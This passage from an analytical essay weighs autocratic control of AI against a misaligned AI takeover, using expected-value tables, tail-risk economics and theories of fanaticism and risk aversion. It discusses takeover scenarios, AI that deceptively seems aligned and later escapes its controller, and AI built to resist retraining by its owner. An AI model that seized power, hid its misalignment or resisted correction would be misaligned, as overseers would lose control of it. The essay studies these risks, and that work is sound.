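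The experiments therefore weaken the argument that AI's alien values will keep it from being cruel. Models trained on human writing can imitate human cruelty, and developers can make them do so by accident. But the experiments involve models much weaker than today's best, and mostly measure what a model writes in reply to a single prompt, so we can't infer from them how likely an AI is to seize power and then pursue cruelty as a goal.

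### Comparing the two tails

Suppose a misaligned takeover has a probability *q* of producing a future worth −1,000 and is otherwise worth 0. Its expected value is −1,000*q*, and putting this into the break-even formula for the base example gives

*p*\* = (30 + 1,000*q*) / 1,030.

The table also shows the results if the worst future is worth −10,000 under either kind of control.

| Chance that misaligned AI produces the worst future | Break-even probability if the worst future is worth −1,000 | Break-even probability if it is worth −10,000 |
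|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 10.3% |

If the worst future has a value of −1,000, autocratic control is worse than misaligned AI only if it is almost 3 percentage points more likely to lead to that future. If the value is −10,000, a difference of 0.3 points is enough. So the worse that future is, the more the ranking depends on which option is more likely to lead to it, and the less it depends on typical outcomes.

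So it is important to consider both risks together. Someone who thinks an autocrat has a 5% chance of creating the worst future should prefer misaligned AI if its chance is 1%, but not if its chance is 3%. That person could study dictators for years and still get the ranking wrong because of a small error in their estimate for AI.

The two worst cases may also differ in severity. An AI that incidentally makes its workers suffer might create a future worth −100, and a 10% chance of that is as bad in expectation as a 1% chance of −1,000. One LessWrong commenter thinks human dictators seldom have strong preferences about other galaxies, so even a terrible one might leave most of the universe in fairly good condition. Another replies that many people have ugly views about how everyone ought to live, and that a power-seeker would send probes to claim every resource anyway.

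One forum participant who doubts that s-risks are likely still gives them "maybe" 1% when defined broadly. If a misaligned takeover had a 1% chance of leading to a future worth −1,000, the break-even probability of the worst regime would be 3.9%. The earlier estimates for China imply a probability of 0.3% to 6.4%, depending on the reference class and on whether a tenth or half of fanatics would create that regime. Most of that range is below 3.9%, which favours autocratic control. But if a misaligned takeover is otherwise worth 15, its expected value is about 5 even with the 1% risk, and the break-even probability falls to 2.4%. The possible good outcomes of misaligned AI therefore need as much attention as the bad ones.

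### When one future leads to the other

An autocrat who races to build advanced AI may lose control of it. In the forecast AI 2027, people give AI systems autonomy because the systems seem aligned, and discover that they aren't only when the systems are strong enough to take over. A dictator whose subordinates are afraid to report problems might be especially likely to misjudge AI systems in this way.

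The risk that the autocrat loses control of the AI makes the choice between the two futures less important, but doesn't by itself reverse which is better. Suppose autocratic control is worth 19.7 and a misaligned takeover is worth −10, each with a 1% chance of the worst future. If the autocrat has a 40% chance of losing control, his victory is worth 0.6 × 19.7 − 0.4 × 10, or 7.8. The gap shrinks from 29.7 points to 17.8.

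The gap shrinks further if AI that escapes from an autocrat is worse than other misaligned AI. A fanatic might train an AI to believe that unbelievers deserve torment, and the AI might still believe this after it stopped obeying him. If 5% of escaped systems produced a future worth −1,000, the autocrat's victory would be worth −8.2, only slightly better than a misaligned takeover at −10. But an imperfect copy of a cruel doctrine might well be less cruel, since most random changes to a precise goal of tormenting people would make an AI worse at achieving it.

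An AI could also inherit more ordinary moral failings. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that uncontrolled AI might share human values that give little priority to preventing suffering. Such an AI could neglect digital minds as easily as a dictator could.

In other cases, it is hard to say who is in charge. One LessWrong commenter points out that any human who takes over the world will rely on AI to observe, decide and act, and asks what a ruler would want after connecting his brain to it. An AI that enforces a dead dictator's goals counts as autocratic control if he deliberately gave it those goals, and as misaligned AI if it picked them up by accident. The victims would suffer equally either way, but counting the same future in both categories would exaggerate the total risk.

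## Should a small chance of the worst outcome settle the choice?

Two people could agree about how every possible ruler and AI would behave and still disagree about whether to risk an autocrat's victory. They might disagree about how bad extreme suffering is compared with lost happiness, whether a very small probability should count in full, or what to do when nobody knows the probability. People often confuse these questions because each can lead someone to say that the worst case "dominates", but a person can be cautious about one and not the others.

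### How bad is torment compared with lost happiness?

A regime might torment everyone it rules, in a future with as many inhabitants as the best attainable one. On a symmetric view, a life of torment is as bad as the best life is good, so this future is worth −100. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone who holds it might think that one life of torment outweighs a hundred of the best lives, which makes the same future worth −10,000. Both valuations assume the same number of victims, the same treatment and the same duration. Yet in the base example, where a typical autocracy is worth 30 and a misaligned takeover is worth 0, the break-even probability of the worst regime is 23% on the symmetric view and 0.3% on the suffering-focused one.

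Different factual assumptions can change the number just as much. At the second person's exchange rate, a regime that torments only 1% of its subjects is worth −70 instead of −10,000. A bare figure of −10,000 therefore combines a forecast with a moral exchange rate, so when people disagree about it, it helps to ask whether they disagree about the forecast or the exchange rate.

People have conflicting intuitions about how much happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Few would accept a day of the worst torture in return for a day of the greatest happiness, or even for a hundred such days. But people routinely drive to parties, accepting a small risk of an agonising death for a few pleasant hours. The best possible life may also be much better than we can imagine, while the worst lives are easier to picture because there are examples in history.

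In *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann argues that we have strong reasons to consider reducing s-risks a top priority, and he focuses on those that are realistic and avoidable. Someone with a symmetric view can accept part of this, since a 10% chance of a future worth −100 lowers the value of autocratic control by 13 points. But a 1% chance lowers it by only 1.3 points, and the typical regime then matters far more.

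A suffering-focused view also changes the value of ordinary regimes. Suppose an ordinary autocracy's future contains 40 points of happiness and 10 points of suffering, for a net value of 30. If suffering counts five times as much, the net value is −10, and an empty world is better even if the worst regime is impossible. This doesn't automatically favour misaligned AI, because any suffering the AI causes also counts five times as much.

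Many people are unsure which view is right. One response is to average the views, weighted by confidence, but then the more extreme view mostly determines the result. A person who is 90% confident in a value of −100 and 10% confident in −10,000 gets an average of −1,090, of which −1,000 comes from the view they think is probably wrong.

### A tail that may have no end

If an analysis ignores every outcome worse than some cutoff, the choice of cutoff can decide the answer, as Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

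His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up now to protect themselves against a future collapse in consumption. It assumes that shocks to the economy follow a bell curve whose width people must estimate from past data. Averaging over all the widths consistent with the data gives a distribution with a fatter tail than any single bell curve. As collapses get deeper, their probability shrinks like a power law, while the harm grows exponentially. Because the harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, the amount people should give up to guarantee one more unit of future consumption is infinite, however many observations they have.

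Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, and he makes the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If it values its survival at about 100 times its annual consumption, the floor is 1% of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. The answer depends heavily on the floor, and nobody knows where it should be.

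Evidence about dictators has a similar weakness. No past regime had advanced AI, so we can learn little from history about how much worse than Hitler or Stalin a future ruler might be. Suppose each tenfold increase in severity makes a future either five or twenty times less likely.

| Value of the future | Probability, if five times less likely at each step | Total expected loss so far | Probability, if twenty times less likely at each step | Total expected loss so far |
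|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 5% | 5 | 5% | 5 |
| −1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.25% | 7.5 |
| −10,000 | 0.2% | 35 | 0.0125% | 8.8 |
| −100,000 | 0.04% | 75 | 0.0006% | 9.4 |

If the probability falls fivefold each time the outcome gets ten times worse, each step adds twice as much expected loss as the last. Autocratic control then ranks above a misaligned takeover if the calculation stops at −1,000, but below it if the calculation continues to −10,000. If the probability falls twentyfold at each step, the total expected loss never exceeds 10, and stopping early changes it little.

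Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls a case "strong tail dominance" if the best policy never settles as ever rarer events are considered, and "weak tail dominance" if rare events matter a lot but the best policy does settle. His example is how far from a fault line to allow buildings. If planning for ever rarer earthquakes moves the minimum distance from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and so on, no distance is best.

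Nordhaus thinks strong tail dominance needs special conditions. In his simplified model, the probability density of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and α measures aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite as long as α is less than *k* + 2, so a fat tail alone doesn't make it infinite. The theorem also needs harm to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, which no real society would do. He also finds that the economic disasters on record don't have a fat enough tail, and concludes that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun".

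The asteroid objection is more convincing for climate change than for dictators. An asteroid or a ruined climate can at worst leave an empty world, worth 0 on the scale used here, but a regime that torments people can go far below that. Weitzman accepts that the problem disappears if we have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, and we have some such knowledge about dictators. If a regime has no more subjects than the best attainable future has inhabitants, and torment is *k* times as bad as the best life is good, the regime's future can't be worse than −100*k*. So anyone who can put a definite number on *k* can also put a limit on how bad that future could be, and the tail is open-ended mainly for people who have no idea what *k* is.

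Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to what we should do, however bad they are. Similarly, if a country's decision doesn't affect the chance of the worst regime, that regime shouldn't affect the decision.

### Should minute probabilities count in full?

Weitzman and Nordhaus both weigh harms by their probabilities, however small. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates what this can require. A donor could spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly save one person from malaria. The same money could instead fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value, and would even if the bednets saved a billion people.

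Philosophers often call this willingness to bet on tiny chances "fanaticism". Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prefer "recklessness" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Their term avoids confusion with fanatical regimes.

Wilkinson admits that recklessness seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors in one experiment were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. He also thinks the alternatives are worse, partly because they make our choices depend on remote events that we can't affect. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a simple version of this argument. A 99% chance of a million happy lives is clearly better than a separate 0.1% chance of ten. If a distant planet will have ten happy lives in the same 99% of cases whatever we do, the totals become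 a 99% chance of 1,000,010 lives and a 99.1% chance of ten. If the distant planet shouldn't affect our choice, we must still prefer the first option, which offers a slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit. If we repeat this step enough times, we must prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the certainty of a much smaller one.

Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a story. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night. To avoid this result, one must either refuse some swap, however much extra life it offers, or deny that if A is better than B and B is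 better than C, then A is better than C. They call refusing the swap "timidity" and find every way of avoiding the result unattractive.

The paradox also applies to suffering, which is closer to the problem of the worst regime. A reckless person would accept many years of certain torment to avoid a minute chance of a vastly longer one. A timid person must at some point say that no increase in a torment's length, however large, outweighs a tiny reduction in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about suffering. An extra year of agony doesn't seem to matter less because many years came before it, which makes it hard to defend timidity by claiming that there is a limit to how bad things can get.

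Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he argues, people can needlessly face a high probability of ending up poor and near death. But a probability's size depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A 1% chance of the worst regime likewise consists of thousands of less likely scenarios involving particular rulers, dates and coups, and it would be silly to dismiss each one because it is unlikely.

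*Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to repair the proposal to ignore small probabilities by adding up related risks first. Driving a single mile without a seatbelt is almost perfectly safe, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a driver should adopt a policy of wearing one. The essay also groups similar outcomes together and shrinks small probabilities gradually to avoid a sudden cut-off. Its author "admits defeat" on a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last, because the method ignores every prize. Cibinel (2023) argues more generally that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to reckless choices or produces circular preferences.

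Every theory of how to weigh very small probabilities has uncomfortable implications. I don't expect people to wait for one without them before ranking AI futures, and fortunately they may not need to.

### Is a few per cent a Pascalian wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists justifies a religious life, because the possible reward is infinite. A Pascalian wager is a choice decided by a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss, and the term is usually dismissive.

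*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that no risk of at least one in a million should be called pascalian. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airlines train pilots to handle a failure, and passengers are glad they do. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of a collision is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

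By this standard, a 1% chance of the worst regime is ten thousand times too high to count as Pascalian. A single decision changes the risk by less than that, but the change is usually still too large to be Pascalian. If a country can cut an autocrat's chance of winning from 30% to 20%, and 1% of such victories lead to the worst regime, it cuts the chance of that regime by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. In the base example, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst regime could change the ranking only if that regime had a value of about −30 million or lower.

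A commenter on the post proposes a different test, which the chance of the worst regime passes less easily. The commenter calls a probability Pascalian if it is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A much smaller probability is acceptable if it rests on good evidence, so a well-founded 1 in a trillion chance that a telescope prevents extinction would count in full. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly distinguishes ignoring low objective chances from ignoring low degrees of belief that reflect our uncertainty about how the world works. The chance of the worst regime is a degree of belief, and 80,000 Hours' hundredfold revision of its estimate for lasting totalitarianism suggests that it is an unreliable one.

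The post's author replies that it is better to lower a shaky estimate as much as is warranted and then take the result at face value. This seems right. Someone who distrusts an estimate of 5% may lower it to 1% or 0.1%, but needs a further reason to lower it to zero. Weak evidence also means the true figure might be higher.

### Choosing without a known probability

Suppose the chance of the worst regime is between 0.5% and 10%, and that regime is worth −1,000. For now, a misaligned takeover is still worth 0.

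One approach is to calculate the expected value from a single best guess, which favours autocratic control if the guess is below 2.9% and misaligned AI if it is above. But the range of 0.5% to 10% doesn't determine the best guess. If every figure in the range is equally plausible, the average is 5.25%, and misaligned AI is better. If 0.5% to 1% is as plausible as 1% to 2% or 4% to 8%, the average is 3.2%, and misaligned AI is still slightly better. The median in that case is only 2.2%, so someone who used it would choose autocratic control, repeating the earlier confusion between typical and average, but with probabilities instead of regimes.

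Some philosophers think it is a mistake to force such vague beliefs into one number. They would keep the whole range, so the expected value of autocratic control ranges from −73 to 24.9. The α-maximin decision rule gives weight α to the most favourable expected value and the remaining weight to the least favourable. Under this rule, autocratic control is better than misaligned AI only if the most favourable value gets at least 75% of the weight. A person who weights the two values equally, or who is averse to unknown probabilities, chooses misaligned AI.

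That result is unfair, however, because nobody knows the probabilities for misaligned AI either, and someone who is cautious about unknown probabilities has to be cautious about both options. If misaligned AI has anywhere from a 0% to a 10% chance of producing a future worth −1,000, its expected value ranges from 0 to −100. Autocratic control is then better at both ends of the range, so it is better for every choice of α.

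Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst case and ignores probabilities. It ranks a misaligned takeover worth 0 above autocratic control whether the chance of the worst regime is 10%, 0.5% or one in a trillion. But if misaligned AI could also produce a future worth −1,000, its worst case would be as bad as the autocrat's, and maximin would not clearly rank either option higher. If a mistake like SignFlip could produce a future worth −100,000, maximin would rank autocratic control higher. The ranking therefore depends on the worst scenario anyone can think of for each side, however far-fetched, which makes maximin a poor guide here.

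The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility lies between maximin and ordinary expected value. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For two outcomes, the value is

worst + *r*(1 − *p*) × (typical − worst),

where *p* is the chance of the worst outcome and *r* is the person's attitude to risk. If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square them, so that a 90% chance of avoiding the worst counts as only 81%.

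| Chance of the worst regime | Expected value of autocratic control | Risk-weighted value, squaring probabilities | Worst case, used by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.9 | 19.7 | −1,000 |
| 1% | 19.7 | 9.5 | −1,000 |
| 2% | 9.4 | −10.8 | −1,000 |
| 3% | −0.9 | −30.9 | −1,000 |
| 5% | −21.5 | −70.4 | −1,000 |
| 10% | −73 | −165.7 | −1,000 |

With this attitude to risk, the verdict changes when the chance of the worst regime reaches about 1.5%, instead of 2.9%. If misaligned AI also has a 1% chance of a future worth −1,000, these thresholds rise to 2.5% and 3.9%. Buchak's rule therefore lowers the acceptable chance of the worst regime by about 1.4 percentage points in both cases, a smaller effect than that of many moral disagreements.

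Gambles define the 100-point scale, though, so a low number may already include a person's caution about risk. Buchak's rule makes sense here only if the −1,000 measures how bad the future is, apart from how anyone feels about risking it.

Risk aversion can also have disturbing consequences. Pettigrew, in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, notes that most measures that raise the chance of a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, though by less. He shows that a risk-averse rule can recommend hastening human extinction where expected value, with the same probabilities and values, recommends delaying it. He also argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. Someone who prefers a misaligned takeover because it would probably leave an empty world reaches a similar conclusion. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies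 that even if we should be very averse to risk, it might be better to reduce the dangers humanity will face than to end humanity to avoid them.

### Changing the odds instead of choosing a future

The same reply applies to the choice between autocratic control of AI and misaligned AI. A government can find out more before it acts, and can try to remove the worst outcomes from either future, so nobody has to pick one of the two as a whole.

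Suppose a country racing an autocrat faces a 30% chance of the autocrat's victory and a 10% chance of a misaligned takeover if it is careful, and a 20% chance of each if it hurries. A misaligned takeover is worth 0, and any outcome besides these two is worth 60. Hurrying is better only if the autocrat's victory has a negative expected value. If the rival is equally likely to be a government with a 0.5% chance of becoming the worst regime or one with a 10% chance, a country that can't tell which it faces should hurry, for an expected value of 31.2. If it could find out first, it would hurry only against the more dangerous rival, and the expected value would rise to 32.4.

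That gain of 1.2 points is worth about as much as making every ordinary autocracy 6.6 points better. Learning which rival the country faces is valuable only because it might change the decision, so it would be worth nothing if hurrying were the better policy against both.

Reducing the chance of the worst regime helps more. If the country could halve that chance for both kinds of rival, an autocrat's victory would have an expected value of about 3 instead of −24. Careful development would become the better policy, with an expected value of 36.9, a gain of 5.7 points. Making the worst regime milder also helps. If the chance of it is 3%, raising its value from −1,000 to −100 adds 27 points to the value of autocratic control, almost as much as the value of a typical autocracy. Developers might attempt this by building AI that refuses to torture anyone, whoever is in charge, and that keeps refusing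 when its owner tries to retrain it. The limit would have to withstand a ruler who is determined to create the worst regime and who has more power than anyone else to remove the limit.

How much priority this deserves still depends on the moral exchange rate. If the worst regime is worth −1,000, cutting its chance from 3% to 1% adds 20.6 points to the value of autocratic control, while making every ordinary autocracy 10 points better adds only 9.7. If the worst regime is worth −100, the same cut adds 2.6 points, and improving ordinary autocracies is the better use of effort. The two changes add the same value when the worst regime is worth about −455.
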